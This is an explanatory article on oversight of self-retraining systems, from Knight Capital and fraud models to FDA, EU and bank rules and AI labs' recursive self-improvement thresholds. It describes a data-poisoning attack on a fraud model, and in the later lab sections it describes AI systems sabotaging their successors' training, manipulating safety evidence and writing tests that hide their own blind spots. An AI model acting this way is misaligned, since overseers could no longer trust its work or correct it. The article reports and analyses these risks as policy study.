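Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a system that did not retrain itself. This account follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

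Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

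On 1 August the new orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If investigating them had cost $200 and prevented the whole loss, it would have been worthwhile by the rule pL > C even if the chance of a real fault was one in two million.

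Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But reaching the limit did not stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm. On average that morning, the unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second. No person can respond that fast, so only a limit that automatically blocked new orders would have kept the loss small.

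Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers where it worked. This restored the earlier, faulty version and activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Several inexpensive measures could have prevented or limited the loss. The SEC mentions having a second person check the installation and a procedure for including the e-mails in normal monitoring. It also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the fault, because 212 incoming orders should not keep producing trades indefinitely. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case.

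### Hostile data

When a system retrains automatically on recent cases, an attacker who can influence those cases or their labels can try to make the model fail without access to the firm's computers. A fraud model learns from customers' payments, a spam filter from messages and users' reports, and a chatbot from users' ratings.

The invented bank counts undisputed payments as genuine. Suppose 100 recent payments fit a certain pattern and 50 of them were thefts, so the model rates the pattern as very risky. If criminals then make 900 matching payments with their own money, nobody disputes them, and the share of thefts falls to 5%. After the next retraining, real thefts that fit the pattern get much lower risk scores. The bank handles about 15 million payments a month, so the 900 make up 0.006% of the data and would hardly change the input score.

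An attacker can also work slowly. A self-updating baseline would follow gradual manipulation just as it follows gradual drift.

Software has difficulty finding labels that are systematically wrong. Adam and colleagues tested this by planting wrong labels in data on incomes and on credit risk. Some were random, and others came from a model's own false alarms. They then looked for these labels with three methods. One flagged cases on which the model had low confidence, and the other two estimated how much each case helped or harmed the model. On the income data, all three found random errors more often than chance would, but the model's own errors were harder to find. On the credit data, no method found the model's own errors better than chance.

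The test involved no attacker, and two of the methods were so slow that the researchers tried them on only 200 cases. But deliberately planted labels are also systematic, and an attacker can choose them to look plausible, so a firm shouldn't expect to filter them all out.

Boundaries can limit the effect of such data. The bank could cap how much any one shop or group of new accounts can influence the training data. It could also test every candidate model on a fixed set of confirmed frauds that outsiders can't add to, and hold the release if the candidate misses a type of fraud that the current model catches. In the example, the candidate's overall accuracy would barely change, but its score on that type of fraud would drop sharply. A person should then review the case, because criminals do abandon old methods, and software can't easily tell whether the pattern has become harmless or someone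 has made it look harmless.

### When waiting for a person does the harm

Despite these cases, it would be a mistake to require a person to approve every update to Cloudflare's feature file. The company wants the file to spread quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and any wait for approval would give a new attack more time to work. A new file every five minutes makes 288 a day, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than nine hours. Like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer of nearly identical files would probably miss most faults.

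Slow updates are a known security problem. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, a 2020 paper, points out that other systems often store a model's outputs and depend on their format, which makes the model hard to replace. Attackers may therefore have a long time to exploit its weaknesses.

Hospitals face a similar problem. ACP Internist reports that one hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts temporarily during the first wave of COVID-19 because its patients had changed so much. Vaid and colleagues accept that a model that is never updated may also get worse. But a hospital that retrains once a year can usually spend a few weeks checking its labels first, whereas a new attack may reach Cloudflare's model within the hour.

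Cloudflare's outage also shows how long people can take to act on a warning. The automated test detected the problem in three minutes, but people took another 173 to stop the distribution. The last 47 of those minutes came after they had identified the file as the trigger. Software might not have found the cause any sooner, since the alternating files could have misled a diagnostic program too.

But engineers didn't need to know the cause to stop the damage. A rule could have halted all recent automatic changes as soon as errors rose sharply, and restored the last file that had worked for an hour. Most services recovered within minutes once Cloudflare put a good file in place, so such a rule might have ended most of the outage before noon. If the cause had been an attack, the rule would have left the model with a slightly outdated file for a few hours, which is much less harmful than a global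 outage.

The same rule would have failed at Knight, where restoring the earlier code spread the fault. The safe response there was to stop sending orders. A firm has to work out in advance which response is safe for each system, because the people on duty won't have time.

Cloudflare's customers also had to choose between acting and waiting. They could redirect visitors to their own servers, which restored their websites but removed Cloudflare's protection and made pages slower. ThousandEyes saw the first customers switch at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X began to fail at around 12:00 and switched at around 13:40. Its site then stayed available, though network delay from Tokyo rose from about 1 millisecond to 112. ThousandEyes advises firms to decide beforehand how long a confirmed failure must last before they switch. With a limit of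 20 minutes, X would have been back more than an hour sooner.

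## What regulators require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Knight Capital's controls only after the firm had lost the money. Other regulators set conditions before a firm puts a model into service. This is harder when a model retrains itself, because the version they examined may be out of use within weeks. The table compares how US medical regulators, the European Union and US bank supervisors handle this problem. The EU column covers systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants.

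| Question | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary? | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator authorises it | The provider; an outside body checks some systems | The bank |
| Which changes need no new permission? | Changes in the authorised plan, made by the plan's methods | Changes the provider fixed in advance, at the first assessment | The guidance asks for no permission |
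| What must the firm monitor? | Safety and performance as changes take effect | Performance and compliance throughout the system's life | The guidance recommends monitoring but cannot compel it |
| When must a person step in? | When a change fails its tests or falls outside the plan | No fixed point, but a person must be able to override or stop the system | No fixed point |

### The FDA's change plans

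The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer generally has to file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer whose model retrains every month could therefore have to file twelve applications a year.

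In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application for the device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same title and three-part structure. The guidance covers all three main routes by which devices reach the US market, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

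The three parts of a plan are:

- The description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. It also states whether every device will change in the same way or whether devices at different hospitals may come to differ.
- The modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
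- The impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

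The protocol should also specify what triggers a retrain, such as a set amount of new data, detected drift or a date. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This helps prevent bio-creep, a slow decline that can result from a series of acceptable losses. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how they will keep the results reliable if they reuse test cases.

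**Automatic updates.** A plan has to state whether software or people will put each change into effect. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, but it treats them as more complex and advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency early. It suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates" but gives no numbers, and how much freedom it allows depends on the device's risks and benefits. Separate quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes, but the 2024 guidance doesn't explain how a person can do this for a device that updates itself continuously.

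**Changes outside the plan.** Before making a change, a manufacturer has to check whether the plan lists it and whether the work followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise it will probably need a new application, as it generally does to change the plan itself. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally puts its device in breach of the law, and the FDA can have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

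### A patient monitor that retrains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it catches) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

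The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on the same 2,000 episodes. The original catches 1,800 and the retrained version 1,790, a loss of half a point. The two versions disagree on 100 episodes, so the standard error of the difference is about √100/2,000, or half a point. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is then

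−0.5 − 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ −1.3 points

This is within the margin. If false alarms have fallen enough, the manufacturer can install the new version, update the instructions and tell users without a new application. With only 200 episodes and the same rates, the lower end would be about −3.1 points, and the same model would fail. Each update is compared with the original device, so ten updates in a row can't lose two points each.

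In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but needs a new application because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in the protocol, so it also needs a new application.

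These rules would have caught part of what went wrong at the invented bank. A sound protocol checks the quality of new training data, and a table half full of zeros should fail that check. But the bank's candidate model passed its performance test because the test data contained the same zeros, and a plan with the same flaw in its test would also let a faulty medical model through. The plan's protection therefore depends on how well the FDA's reviewers can spot a weak test in advance.

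### How many devices use a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a survey of FDA records by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, which found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of changes. For the rest, a hospital may not be able to find out how its device is allowed to change.

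The researchers call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to wider use have not been identified. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need an application. Another reason may be that manufacturers have to foresee a change to describe it. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee changes when they apply.

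The figures count plans, so they don't show how many devices have been updated under one. The makers of at least one device, Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung disease, have retrained it under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. It also could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

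Most other AI devices stay fixed once they are on the market, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale. This avoids the risk of a bad retrain but leaves the model exposed to drift. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture gradual decline, because it isn't an event that anyone has to report. A fixed model could therefore get slowly worse for years without crossing any limit the regulator monitors.

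### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems for listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification, or products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The duties would apply to a model that decided which customers could have a loan, but not to the invented bank's fraud model, because the entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection.

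Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

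The Act doesn't fix a measurement at which a person must step in, except when a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. But two officers who look at the same blurred photograph, and know the system has matched it, will probably make many of the same mistakes.

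Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after sale distorts its own training data through its outputs. Providers must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If its scoring model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, the lender gets no repayment data from them to correct the error. The lender could approve a small random share of rejected applicants, as some firms do with suspicious payments, but the Act leaves the choice of remedy to the provider.

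**Article 43, changes fixed in advance.** Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs another after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documents. This resembles the FDA's plans, but a provider of credit-scoring software carries out its own assessment, so no outside body has to approve the limits it sets on future changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be. A provider might write only "monthly retraining on new repayment records", but a regulator couldn't tell from this when a retrain had gone too far unless the provider also added limits on accuracy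 for each group of applicants.

**Article 72 (monitoring after sale)** requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must have a written plan for this. Much of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system, and in consumer credit, label delay can hold it up for a year or more.

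Together, these articles require more human oversight of some jobs in the retraining loop than of others. Article 14 gives people power over a system's outputs while it runs, but doesn't require anyone to permit a retrain or approve a release. If the provider has described the retraining in advance, a system could retrain itself and install the new version every night without anyone's consent and still comply, as long as somebody could override its decisions the next day.

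### What applies now in the EU

The oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | Applies from |
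|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 26, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 43 and 72 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 43 and 72 of the Act. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The articles therefore seem to have no systems to apply to before December 2027.

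The Omnibus also changed the monitoring duty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was going to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need a plan. One reason the EU gives for the change is that each provider can fit its monitoring to its own organisation.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption contains no reference to retraining. If a monthly retrain on new data leaves the "design" unchanged, a private lender's scoring model that went into service in November 2027 could retrain for years without meeting Articles 14 and 15. The model would lose the exemption within a month if a retrain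 counts as a significant change, and lenders would then have a reason to stop updating old models, even when drift had made them less accurate.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes a proposal to add change plans to the EU's medical device law. Currently, an update can require a new assessment under that law too, and manufacturers often avoid the cost by selling a model that never changes.

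### US banks set their own thresholds

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaces SR 11-7, which had guided US banks since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In the guidance, regulators ask banks to compare a model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors persist outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The regulators don't set the thresholds or say how long an error has to persist. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the timing can depend on the model's purpose, the data available and how often the model changes.

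Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may act, however, if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. A threshold can therefore still matter indirectly, because a bank that suffered a large loss after ignoring its own threshold would find it hard to argue that its practices had been safe.

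The guidance covers the invented bank's fraud model if the bank is large enough. The model's 30% limit on alert precision is the kind of threshold the guidance refers to. But the guidance would not have required the system to call an engineer on Monday, when the input score jumped, or even on Thursday, when precision crossed the limit.

Two of the recommendations would have helped, however. One is "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. The engineer who let the candidate through because it scored better didn't provide this. The other is to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. A bank that had listed which models and tests used the table of average spending might have noticed that a fault in the table could cause errors in the model and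 its test at the same time.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers a bank's fraud model but not an AI agent that investigates the model's faults and decides when to retrain it. The agent's decisions may matter more than the model's, because one wrong diagnosis can put a bad model into service for every customer.

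### Does naming an overseer make a system safer?

The main criticism of oversight duties is that they assign a person without ensuring that the person can do the job. In November 2026 McClune argued that the AI Act requires someone with competence, training and authority, but that nobody explains how to provide or enforce this, or who the person should be. She adds that the systems penalise the person who can override them. She also mentions contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers. 404 Media reported in September that several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the grading, so employing a human reviewer does not guarantee that a human does the review.

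McClune's opinion article understates how much the law specifies, since Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do. Her central point has better support from experiments than from her own examples. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, every session had a person who could read each command and refuse it, yet about 86% of the testers approved the dangerous one. This arrangement would seem to meet much of Article 14, which requires that a person be able to step in but sets no standard for how often they do so when it matters.

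The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so naming an overseer on a form is not enough, and it places part of the burden on the designer. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and the EU postponed the duties partly so that standards and guidance could be ready first. The Federal Reserve argues that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A fixed rule that a person must approve every retrain would suit a hospital that retrains once a year but would fail at a firm that releases a model every five hours.

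This is a good reason not to write one threshold into law, but a weaker reason not to ask for evidence. A regulator could let each firm design its own oversight but require the firm to test its reviewers with planted faults and report the results. The FDA already treats models this way. The manufacturer of the patient monitor chooses its own margin but must show with data that the new version stays within it. However, the plan that sets this margin includes no test of the engineer who approves the update.

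## Boundaries at AI laboratories whose models help build the next ones

The maker of a patient monitor decides how to retrain its model, what the model should aim for and which tests a new version must pass. Retraining changes only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. At a large AI laboratory, models can write training code, produce training data, design tests and grade the results, so a model may influence almost everything that shapes its successor.

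Using models to help build their successors weakens the approval gate. The invented bank's gate failed because the candidate and the test used the same broken table. Similarly, a model that helps write its successor's tests can pass on its own blind spots. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also considers deliberate sabotage, in which AI systems that do much of the work inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

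A laboratory also has no stable measure to set a boundary on. The bank can track alert precision for years because it means the same thing every week, but a laboratory builds each model to do things the last one couldn't. Laboratories therefore set limits on how much of the research their models can do, or on how fast the models improve.

### Routine development and recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI, the improved system makes the next improvement, and so on. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, runs a project on how to govern it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can suggest a line of code to an engineer or run experiments all night,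 and a limit based only on ability would treat both uses alike. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

One simple way to sort configurations is by what the model may change without a person's consent.

| The model may change | Example | What can still stop a bad change |
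|---|---|---|
| The weights | A scheduled retrain on new data | Tests and objectives that people wrote |
| The method | An agent rewrites the training code | The same tests and objectives |
| The tests | An agent writes its successor's safety tests | Tests that the agent can't alter |
| The objective | An agent decides what to reward in its successor | People who check the objective itself |

Cursor's five-hour loop belongs in the first row because its staff set the reward. The step from the second row to the third matters most, because an independent test can still reveal a bad training method, but people may miss the problem if the model also controls the test.

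### Where three laboratories draw the line

The table compares three published frameworks with thresholds for automated AI research: Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ability | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent | Models could replace any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at similar cost |
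| Threshold for pace | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Who decides | The company, with outside review of its reports | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal councils |
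| What follows | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and public reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until adequate safeguards are defined | Stronger security and a safety review, including before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's threshold for a halt is much higher than Anthropic's doubling, but reaching it has a stricter consequence. Both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are conditional. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind notes that some measures are much less valuable if other developers don't adopt them.

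Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, making training nine times as effective. Doubled progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years of normal gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. AI that only doubled the pace of algorithmic research would bring overall progress to 1.5 times the normal rate, short of the threshold.

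The comparison also depends on a baseline that nobody can observe directly. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

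Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. None of these steps requires it to stop or slow its research.

The same document sets a higher standard for the whole industry. A developer should argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that training has not given the models dangerous goals. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't.

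### Commitments that Anthropic dropped

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, set separate thresholds for the ability to automate entry-level AI research and the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. If a model crossed the first, lower threshold, the policy required a written case that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

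On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of automating a beginner's job, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The new thresholds are the replacement of all research staff and a doubling of progress, both much further away than the old one. A separate part of the policy still covers misaligned systems in high-stakes work, and Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

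The rewrite also removed Anthropic's broader commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the risk to society depends on all developers, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits the company with announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements harder. He also reports the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake, and prefers ambitious goals. Anthropic's argument about competitors is good against a long pause by a single company, but less convincing against precautions that would slow the company only slightly, such as keeping a set of tests that its models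 can't alter.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so it had to describe its risks in filings with the US securities regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the filings' passage on AI research.

| Filing | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
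| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by the models it expected to build |

The last filing does not name the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that it did not meet the threshold. The assessment is compatible with the filing because it covers only that model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

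In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic also warned that its models could improve faster than it can develop, test and install safeguards for them. According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models alone without effective human oversight, and was considering changing its policy to keep their development under human control.

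A threshold based on forecasts has an advantage when measurements arrive late. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, a company that measures its average pace over the past 12 months will see only 1.5 times the old rate after six months. The average takes a full year to double, and by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in two years. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast.

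### An outside measurement close to the line

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

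The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but considered this very uncertain.

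The company can't tell from these numbers whether the pace has doubled, but under the cost rule it can decide on precautions without knowing. If there is a 40% chance that it has crossed the threshold, a precaution is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 40% of the loss it would prevent after a crossing. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the precaution is very expensive compared with that loss.

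Anthropic's estimate had been close to the threshold for months. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it considered a factor above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

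In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. People who accept the same definition and broadly the same data can therefore disagree about whether a company has to act.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from a new model's faults, but the threshold concerns models doing research inside the company, which a pause in general release doesn't in itself stop. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace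 of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

### What a laboratory can hand over to its models

METR's estimate of faster progress covers well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny, so it doesn't show whether models are also getting better at open-ended work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

Tasks with a clear measure of success suit automation because an agent can try a method, see the score and try again, much as a retraining system does with a candidate model. But for these tasks, people have already decided what counts as a failure and how to measure it, so good results don't show that agents can find a failure nobody has defined, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests missed in 2025.

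According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers. This is compatible with METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, since a model can greatly speed up research without replacing the people who direct it.

Delegating research to AI models also makes it harder to follow. Anthropic warned investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose track of some processes, and people may then find them difficult to understand and control.

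A laboratory could have several models check a piece of research and vote on it, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes. A majority vote of 13 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right 77% of the time. Thirteen copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their vote would add little.

A laboratory could therefore let agents search for solutions to problems that people have defined, and test the results on cases the agents haven't seen. The evidence doesn't support letting the same agents choose the problems or decide which safety proposals to drop. But if agents produce ideas a hundred times faster than before and people still choose among them, the people will become the bottleneck and will be under pressure to approve ideas without reading them.

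### Can a laboratory police its own line?

Anthropic's conduct supports arguments on both sides. Its staff know the data best, and many of the relevant measurements didn't exist when it wrote its first policy, so a fixed rule from outside might have relied on the wrong ones. It has published its own lapses, including a round of 2024 tests that it finished three days late. It gave access to METR, which took no payment and published its disagreement. Just before selling shares, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, although it could have pointed to the ambiguous data and waited. The filing carried legal weight because a company that misleads investors can face penalties.

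Outside review also seems to affect what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to update the public version broadly as anticipated in METR's updated review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

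But Anthropic still defines the threshold, estimates the baseline, decides when it has crossed the threshold and can change the consequences. It also controls much of what the public learns. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate and may even be good for safety, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about AI's risks comes from AI companies, which the US government has encouraged to police themselves.

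Anthropic also gains from each faster generation of models, so Mitchell and colleagues' proposed ban on reviewers with an interest in the outcome would exclude everyone who works there. Outside critics doubt it can resist the pressure to move faster. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

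On this record, self-policing has worked better for disclosure than for restraint. Investors and the public learned that Anthropic considers the threshold met, but its policy does not require it to slow the research.

In its policy, Anthropic writes that third parties, rather than the developers themselves, should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and rules on the overall pace of AI. He considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

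Placing evaluators inside a company would remove much of the delay, but they would also need authority. METR had access to the private figures and could publish its view that the July models might have crossed the threshold. The decision remained Anthropic's, however, and the company did not declare the threshold met until November.
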